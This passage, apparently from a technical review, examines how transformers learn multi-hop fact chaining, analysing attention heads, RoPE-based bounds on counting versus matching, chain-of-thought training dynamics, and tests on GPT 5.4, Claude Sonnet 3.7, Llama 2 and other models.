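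| Input token | Score for Paul | Score for Ida | Score for Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| First relation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second relation | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The relations select the kind of answer, and Ruth's row gives Ida a higher score than Max. The model never retrieves Paul. Ida's advantage comes from how gradient descent treats related rows. The bridge and the second fact give Paul's row high scores for both Paul and Ida. Ruth's row must also have a high score for Paul, and the simplest weights reuse Paul's pattern, which includes the high score for Ida. Without the bridge, Ruth's row gives Ida no advantage, and Ida and Max tie.

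GPT-2's output scores had a similar structure, and its accuracy fell along with the uniform-attention model's as the number of relations grew. Both findings suggest that GPT-2 used the same shortcut, though they don't rule out that some of its heads also mattered.

An earlier study suggests that it also matters whether a model needs two facts in sequence or side by side. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Wang and colleagues kept training models long after they had fitted the training data. Grokking is the name for generalisation that appears only at this late stage. In composition questions, one fact leads to the next, as with Ruth's grandchild. In comparison questions, the model needs both facts together, such as the ages of two people. The models eventually generalised on both types, but when the facts had never appeared in any two-fact training question, they succeeded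 only on comparison.

The researchers traced the difference to which layers store the facts. The model can make a comparison by retrieving both facts at once in the lower layers and comparing them higher up. For a composition, it can look up the second fact only after the first, so a higher layer must also have access to that second fact. If training has stored the fact only in the lower layers, the model can't use it for the second hop.

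### Answering at once or writing each hop

A model that writes out each hop can read the result back as input. Yang and colleagues' one-layer model finds paths this way, while Brinkmann and colleagues' six-layer model searches backwards internally before it writes the next node. The two models also differ in input format and training, so comparing them doesn't show how much writing out the hops contributes by itself.

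When a model writes out intermediate steps, training can correct each one, and the model can read earlier steps when computing later ones. Mușat's intermediate targets provide only the correction, because his models had to produce the whole chain at once and could not read any of it back. The extra correction was enough for them to learn, but longer chains still required deeper models. Reading the steps back removes that need for depth because the model can reuse the same layer on each new result.

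In *Iteration Head* (2024), Cabannes and colleagues described an attention mechanism for these written steps. At each step, the mechanism retrieves the next input item, and the model combines it with the state it has just written. The researchers tracked how the mechanism emerged during training and measured how well the resulting skill transferred to other tasks.

In *Learning Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought State Tracking in a Solvable Transformer Model*, Forner, Kühn and colleagues (2026) derive equations for a simplified version. The input lists ten actions and a starting state. Each action is a permutation, a rule that assigns a new state to each of 32 possible states. The model must apply the actions in order and output the state after each one.

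For example, suppose P swaps states 1 and 2, and Q turns 1 into 2, 2 into 3 and 3 into 1. With the actions P and Q and the starting state 1, the full sequence is "P Q 1 2 3". The model needs the P when it reads the 1 and the Q when it reads the 2, and each is two places back. With ten actions, the one it needs is always ten places back. A single positional head can therefore find the right action at every step, whereas the number task seems to need another positional head for each hop.

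After the head has retrieved an action, a separate part of the model, the logic module, applies it to the current state. Forner and colleagues describe training with three quantities:

- A is the share of attention on the correct action.
- R measures how closely the module's rule for each action matches the correct rule.
- S measures how much each rule resembles the correct rules for other actions.

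Leaving out constants and a factor that shrinks as the answers improve, they change at these rates:

rate of A: A(1 − A)(R − S)

rate of R: A + (1 − A)/32

rate of S: (1 − A)/32

At the start, the ten actions share the attention equally, so A is 0.1, while R and S are zero. Attention can't improve yet because the module has no rules that make one action more useful than another. R initially grows at a rate of 0.128 and S at 0.028, so the module learns a mix of right and wrong rules. As the gap R − S grows, training starts to increase the head's attention to the correct action. Once A reaches 1, S stops growing and R's rate becomes 1, about eight times its initial value.

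Simulations with 100 random seeds agreed closely with the equations. Attention stayed near its starting level for roughly the first 1,000 of 20,000 epochs, then rose rapidly. The logic module therefore starts to learn first, but most of its alignment with the correct rules comes only after attention has focused. In this model, the order follows from the equations and doesn't depend on a particular random seed.

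Throughout training, the correct action received a similar amount of attention at every step of the sequence. We would expect this if all ten steps use the same head. In Mușat's 24-layer model, by contrast, heads for later hops formed after those for earlier ones.

Forner and colleagues also explain why the final answer improves so suddenly. It depends on ten steps in a row, and their approximate formula includes a small chance that the model recovers from an error. It gives these values:

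| Accuracy on one step | Accuracy on the final state |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 13% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Final accuracy can therefore jump while one-step accuracy improves gradually, much as in the three-parameter model described earlier.

Several restrictions make the model easy to understand. It has one head with fixed values, and every token has the same embedding, so attention can depend only on position. The current state is already available where the model needs it. In a standard transformer, other heads might have to fetch that state, and the MLP would have to learn a structure that Forner and colleagues built into the logic module.

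### Which differences lead back to particular heads

The studies support explanations at different levels. Only some connect a difference between tasks to individual attention heads.

| What varied | Evidence about the cause | Level of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the path | Yang and colleagues follow the weights of both heads | Particular heads, with roles fixed in advance |
| Intermediate results in the target | Mușat identifies the heads in successful runs | Heads with intermediate results, loss alone without them |
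| Ranking in context or in weights | Geerts and colleagues remove heads from the in-context model | Heads in context, representations in the weights |
| Single facts shown or not | Ye and colleagues compare learning speed | Accuracy curves for the speed difference |
| Identity bridges | Researchers patch hidden states and inspect output scores | Representations |
| Composition or comparison | Wang and colleagues locate where facts become available | Layers |

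The in-context half of the ranking experiment has the strongest causal evidence, because removing heads changed the model's performance. These ablations show that the trained model uses induction heads to answer questions about neighbors, but not that forming those heads prevented it from learning transitive inference. Researchers could test that by blocking induction heads from the start of training and seeing whether the model learns to rank distant pairs or fails on neighbors too.

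## Longer inputs and large language models

Urrutia and colleagues trained the number model and the letter model only on inputs of 17 tokens. Longer inputs are harder for any attention head, even if the added tokens are irrelevant, because every token takes some share of the attention. Suppose a head gives the correct token a logit 5.65 higher than every other token's. The correct token then gets 95% of the attention among 16 tokens, but 25% among 850.

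This dilution affects both positional and symbolic heads. To compare them, Urrutia and colleagues examine how the lead changes with length. They define a head's discrepancy as the largest gap, over inputs of a given length, between its highest and second-highest attention logits. If the discrepancy is zero, the head can't distinguish the correct token from its closest rival. They derive an upper bound on the discrepancy for each of their two single-angle constructions.

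### A bound for counting

In the Selective Index construction, the correct token has a logit of 1, and a token t places away has a logit of cos(tθ), where θ is the RoPE angle. An adjacent token has a logit of cos θ, so the correct token's lead over the highest-scoring other token is at most 1 − cos θ.

Length matters because the rotation eventually wraps round. The proof uses the pigeonhole principle, by which two of n + 1 objects in n boxes must share a box:

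1. Mark the n + 1 angles 0, θ, 2θ and so on up to nθ on a circle.
2. Cut the circle into n arcs of 2π/n each. Two of the marked angles must fall in the same arc.
3. If these two are t steps apart, then t steps come within 2π/n of a whole number of turns.
4. A token t places from the correct one therefore has a logit of at least cos(2π/n). Since 1 − cos x is never more than x²/2, it trails by at most 2π²/n².

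Together, the two limits give

Δ_Index(n) ≤ min(1 − cos θ, 2π²/n²)

For θ = 0.8 and n = 16, the two terms are 0.303 and 0.077, so the bound is 0.077. The true lead is much smaller. Eight steps of 0.8 radians make 6.4, just over a full turn of 6.28, so a token eight places from the correct one trails by only 0.007.

The proof has a gap, because it assumes that the input contains a token t places from the correct one for every t it might need. This is true if the correct token is at one end of the input. If it is in the middle, the input extends only about n/2 places in either direction, and the same argument gives a bound of 8π²/n², four times as large. For example, if the query at position 100 is the number 50, the correct token is at position 50. With θ = 0.8, the closest competing token is 47 places away and scores 0.0049 lower, while the published bound for n = 100 is 0.0020. The corrected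 bound still shrinks as 1/n², so the comparison with Retrieval doesn't change.

### A bound for matching

In the Retrieval construction, as explained earlier, RoPE gradually turns one letter's direction towards that of its neighbor in the alphabet. If neighboring letters are ω apart, this wrong letter has a logit of cos(ω − dθ) at a distance of d places. It comes closest to the correct letter at the start of the input, about n places back, which gives

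Δ_Retrieval(n) ≤ 1 − cos(ω − nθ)

The formula describes an unfavorable input, in which the wrong letter is where it reduces the gap most. It isn't an upper bound on the gap for all inputs, because an input may not contain the neighboring letter. If all the wrong pairs begin with the letter on the opposite side of the circle, the gap is close to 2.

Urrutia and colleagues compare the bounds at angles taken from the trained models, θ = 0.8 for Index and θ = 0.0027 for Retrieval. With eight letters, ω is 2π/8, or 0.785. The last two columns show how much a head would have to multiply its logits to give the correct token nine times as much attention as the next-highest token, if the lead equaled the bound.

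| Construction | Bound, n = 16 | Bound, n = 100 | Multiplier, n = 16 | Multiplier, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 0.077 | 0.0020 | 28 | 1,113 |
| Retrieval | 0.263 | 0.130 | 8 | 17 |

When the input grows from 16 to 100 tokens, the Index bound falls to about a fortieth of its value, while the Retrieval bound falls by half. Training on short inputs sets the multiplier, which stays the same on longer inputs. A multiplier that works at 16 tokens is therefore far too small for counting at 100 tokens, but still about half as large as matching requires.

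If θ is zero, the Retrieval bound doesn't depend on length. Counting has no such escape, because it needs the rotation.

### The trained models on longer inputs

To test the prediction, Urrutia and colleagues lengthened the inputs by adding tokens at the front, before the part of the target window that contains the answer. This left the chain and all its distances unchanged, so the model could ignore the added tokens. The letter model's accuracy stayed above 90% for inputs of up to 850 tokens, about 50 times the training length, but the number model barely worked beyond its training length.

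The bounds predict this ranking. Urrutia and colleagues also see that the accuracy curves closely resemble the bounds in shape, but they plot the bounds only up to 100 tokens. On longer inputs, the letter model does much better than the theory allows.

With the stated angle, the Retrieval bound reaches zero when nθ equals ω, at about 291 tokens. At that distance, the rotation has aligned the neighboring letter with the correct one. The formula's value then rises again, and at 850 tokens it is 0.94, higher than at 16. This rise doesn't mean that retrieval recovers, because an 850-token input still includes the position 291 tokens back, and a head with this one angle can't distinguish a neighboring letter there from the correct one.

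The angle is also a generous choice, because it is the smallest typical angle of any layer in the letter model. It comes from layer 2, the third of the twelve. At the typical angles of the other eleven layers, the bound would reach zero between 9 and 245 tokens.

So the letter model can't be working like the single-angle construction. Each head has 64 angles, and the typical angle is only an average over them. The slowest angle turns by about 0.000115 radians per token, which would bring the bound to zero only after about 6,800 tokens. The model may rely on its slowest angles when the input is long, or combine several angles so that no wrong letter matches on all of them.

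The number model also departs from the construction. With a single angle of 0.8, its lead at the training length would be the 0.007 calculated above, which is too small to be practical, and the trained model's typical angle, 0.866, does little better. Yet the model is accurate at that length, probably because several angles work together here too. With two equally weighted angles, the pigeonhole argument guarantees a close rival only within about 2π²/n, or 0.2 at 100 tokens, and with more angles it guarantees even less. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a head with many angles must fail at 100 tokens.

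A simpler explanation for the number model's failure is that training never tested its attention beyond 16 places. The loss didn't push down the logits at 30 or 200 places, and with fast angles some of those logits are bound to be high. The letter model wasn't trained on such distances either, but its slow angles change the logits very little as distance grows. This explanation gives fast rotation the same role as Urrutia and colleagues do, but it implies that training on longer inputs might solve much of the problem, at least up to the length used in training.

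Researchers could test the theory more directly by training letter models with a single RoPE angle. An angle of 0.0027 should start to cause confusion at around 291 tokens and an angle of 0.0054 at around 145. Doubling the alphabet to 16 letters should halve both lengths. If accuracy broke down at the predicted lengths, discrepancy would be a useful quantitative measure as well as a way to rank the two tasks.

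#### What the added tokens contain

Urrutia and colleagues describe the added tokens only as extra symbols, but the tokens' exact content matters in the letter task. The task has only eight letters, so more than 800 added pairs must repeat them many times.

If the researchers had drawn the pairs freely, about one in eight, or roughly 100, would have begun with the same letter as the answer, and most of those would have had the wrong number. A head that matches letters could not then have picked out the right pair. Accuracy above 90% therefore suggests that the added pairs followed the unique-path rule.

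But that rule limits the test in other ways. A four-hop chain uses four letters, so the added pairs can begin only with the other four, unless they are copies of the answer. If the researchers allowed copies, the extra tokens would help the model, because attending to any copy would give the right answer. If they didn't allow copies, the answer would begin with a letter that occurs only once in a window of hundreds of pairs, and the shortcut described earlier would rule out nearly every other pair.

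The number task has 120 letters and no such rule, so the added letters can be anything. This makes the two tests less closely matched than the tasks were during training. A letter task with hundreds of letters would allow long inputs with less repetition. It would also reduce ω, which would make the Retrieval bound stricter.

### Counting and matching in large language models

Urrutia and colleagues then gave one-hop versions of both tasks to three commercial models, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, with reasoning turned off. Each prompt explained the rule, gave solved examples and asked for a single-token answer. In the number task, the last token gives the number of places to count back, so the 5 in "a z b y c x d w 5" leads to y. In the letter task, the last token of "a4 b3 c2 d1 fc" leads to c2.

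The researchers used windows of 12 to 300 tokens and ran the experiment five times with new sequences. The table shows the mean accuracy at three lengths.

| Window length | GPT 5.4, number | GPT 5.4, letter | GPT 5.5, number | GPT 5.5, letter | Sonnet 3.7, number | Sonnet 3.7, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 98% | 96% | 55% | 87% | 40% | 92% |
| 32 | 45% | 99% | 23% | 96% | 15% | 88% |
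| 300 | 6% | 40% | 4% | 50% | 5% | 80% |

Accuracy on the number task falls much faster in all three models. At length 300, it is about the same as guessing one of 26 letters at random. The standard deviation across runs was never more than 6 percentage points, which is too small to explain the gap between the tasks.

The choice of models favors the letter task, however. Urrutia and colleagues accepted a model only if it scored at least 85% on the letter task at length 16. They set no such condition for the number task, so a model that was good at counting but poor at matching could not have entered the comparison. The 85% threshold excluded Qwen 3.6 Plus, GPT 4.1 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. The researchers also excluded newer Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, because these wrote out their reasoning on longer sequences instead of answering with one token.

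GPT 5.5 and Sonnet 3.7 were already weak on the number task at length 12, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of length. GPT 5.4 is the most informative case because it started out strong on both tasks. By length 48, its accuracy had fallen to 17% on the number task but was still 99% on the letter task.

Even this contrast may have little to do with RoPE. In the small-model test, the numbers never exceeded 16, and only the irrelevant part of the input grew. In these prompts, a longer window also allows larger numbers, up to 300, which makes the counting harder. Ordinary text also often trains a model to find an earlier occurrence of a name or word, but rarely to find the word exactly 137 places back.

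Tokenisation may add to the difficulty, because a pair such as k7 may be two tokens for these models and a number such as 137 may be one or several. The prompt also has the word "Output" after the sequence, so the model has to count from a different position than the one where it produces its answer. Because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the architecture of these models, we don't know whether a theorem about RoPE applies to them.

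To separate the effect of input length from that of counting to large numbers, the researchers could keep the numbers between 1 and 10 and add letters to the front of the input, as they did for the small models. If GPT 5.4's accuracy still fell, input length would be the more likely cause, but if it stayed high, the problem would be counting to large numbers.

### Two-hop questions with distractor chains

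One-hop tests can't show whether a large model chains lookups. Guo and colleagues tested for chaining in Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, before any fine-tuning. They wrote six templates about family relations, geography, biology and time zones. One biology prompt gives a species' genus and that genus's family, and the model must complete a sentence naming the species' family. The researchers filled the templates with common first names or invented terms, such as "Zorvath" for a place, so that the model could not rely on what it already knew.

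With a single chain in the prompt, Llama 2 gave the right answer. When the researchers added one distractor chain and shuffled the statements, the probability of the right answer fell by about half in every category, as we would expect if the model were guessing between the two possible ends. With more chains, the model still gave the correct end about the same probability as each wrong end.

This resembles the guessing stage of the researchers' three-layer model. They concluded that Llama 2's training had ended just before the jump from guessing to following chains, and predicted that a little more training would produce it. They fine-tuned the model on 1,000 prompts, each with one correct chain and one distractor, for 1,000 steps of four prompts each. Afterwards it gave the correct answer a high probability, even in prompts with five chains, where guessing would give at most 20%.

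With one distractor, three other untrained models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and OLMo 7B, behaved much like Llama 2. With more distractors, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 gave the correct answer a higher probability, while OLMo gave it a lower one. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the stronger models are close to the jump.

The best evidence that Llama 2 learned to chain facts is its transfer from two chains to five. A model that had only learned to choose between two candidates would not be expected to succeed with five. But the researchers used the same kind of prompt throughout, so the result doesn't show that Llama 2 learned to chain facts stated in other ways.

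This result also doesn't show that Llama 2 learned the same mechanism as the small model, since both the sequential query and double induction would transfer to five chains. Guo and colleagues inspected the attention heads only in their three-layer model. They also predicted an abrupt jump during fine-tuning, but compared Llama 2 only before and after fine-tuning.

#### Guessing in models trained on a trillion tokens

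In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) reports that even large amounts of ordinary text did not teach models to chain two facts. The finding is based on 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, all trained from scratch. They include transformers and three types of linear model, which replace attention with a running memory of fixed size. Most of the models trained on a trillion tokens, and some of the smallest on two trillion.

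The two-hop question in this study comes with only six facts. Three sentences give three people's birth years, and three more each say that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. For example, Ruth was born in 1950, Tom was born in the same year as Ruth, and the question asks for Tom's birth year. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy.

No model beat that figure reliably. The 8-billion-parameter transformers came closest, with about 50%, which is the score a model would get by solving a quarter of the questions and guessing on the rest. Most of the advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of background text.

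Half of the models had Canon layers, which add to each token a weighted sum of its own vector and those of the three tokens before it. These layers can do much of what a previous-token head (the first part of an induction head) does. They improved multi-hop retrieval in earlier experiments on synthetic data with models of under 100 million parameters, but they did not solve the problem in the large models. The large models apparently lacked more than local copying. The missing part may be the second lookup, which ordinary text rarely trains by itself.

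Allen-Zhu recommends including simple reasoning examples early in pretraining, because such skills can be hard to add later. Llama 2's quick recovery seems to contradict this, but 1,000 prompts from six templates may teach a model to answer that type of prompt without teaching it to chain facts in general. Testing the fine-tuned Llama 2 on the birth-year questions would show whether it learned the general ability.

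#### Memorised facts

Scores on questions about facts the model has memorised are also inconclusive. Redwood Research published a test in which models must combine such facts without writing out steps. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions, while Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% and 34%. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

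The improvement between these models is large, but this skill may not use the same heads that chain facts in the input. How a model learned the facts also matters. Redwood Research cites earlier work by Balesni and colleagues, in which models were much worse at combining made-up facts learned in fine-tuning than facts learned in pretraining.

### Finding the heads in a large model

These tests measure only the models' answers. Evidence about heads in large models comes from the earlier scoring study of Gemma, Qwen and Llama, which found positional and symbolic heads in a one-hop task. Nobody has yet shown that such heads carry out successive hops in a large model. Outside researchers can't test this in GPT 5.4 or Claude Sonnet 3.7 because they can't inspect the weights, but they could test it in a fine-tuned Llama.

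Suppose a prompt contains four facts: Ruth is the mother of Paul, Paul is the father of Ida, Tom is the father of Eva, and Eva is the mother of Max. The question is who Ruth's grandchild is. If the model uses the sequential query, its last position should hold the bridge, Paul, after the first hop. Researchers could replace the vector at that position with one from a second prompt, in which Ruth is the mother of Eva and the question is the same, so that only the bridge differs. The model should then answer Max if it uses the sequential query, but still Ida if it uses double induction, because double induction never needs the last position to hold the bridge.

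Researchers could then look for the heads that write the bridge to the last position and the heads that use it for the next lookup. Scoring these heads on prompts with reordered facts would show whether they are symbolic, as results from the small models suggest. Many heads may contribute in a large model, so researchers would have to disable them in groups and compare the effect with disabling equally large groups of other heads.

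A head suited to counting should shift its attention by one place when the number in the query rises by one, and keep attending to the same place when two letters are swapped. Researchers could measure the gap between the head's two highest logits as they lengthen the input. If the gap closed at about the length where accuracy falls, discrepancy would help explain a large model's failure. The model could still fail at shorter lengths because of tokenisation or too little training on the task.

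To show that the heads form in the same order as in small models, researchers would need checkpoints from training. Allen-Zhu has released the 16 transformers from the study, including 8-billion-parameter models that can barely answer a two-hop question. Researchers could fine-tune one of these on such questions and save a checkpoint every few steps. If it learns the way the small models do, attention from the last position to the bridge and then to the end should sharpen when accuracy jumps.
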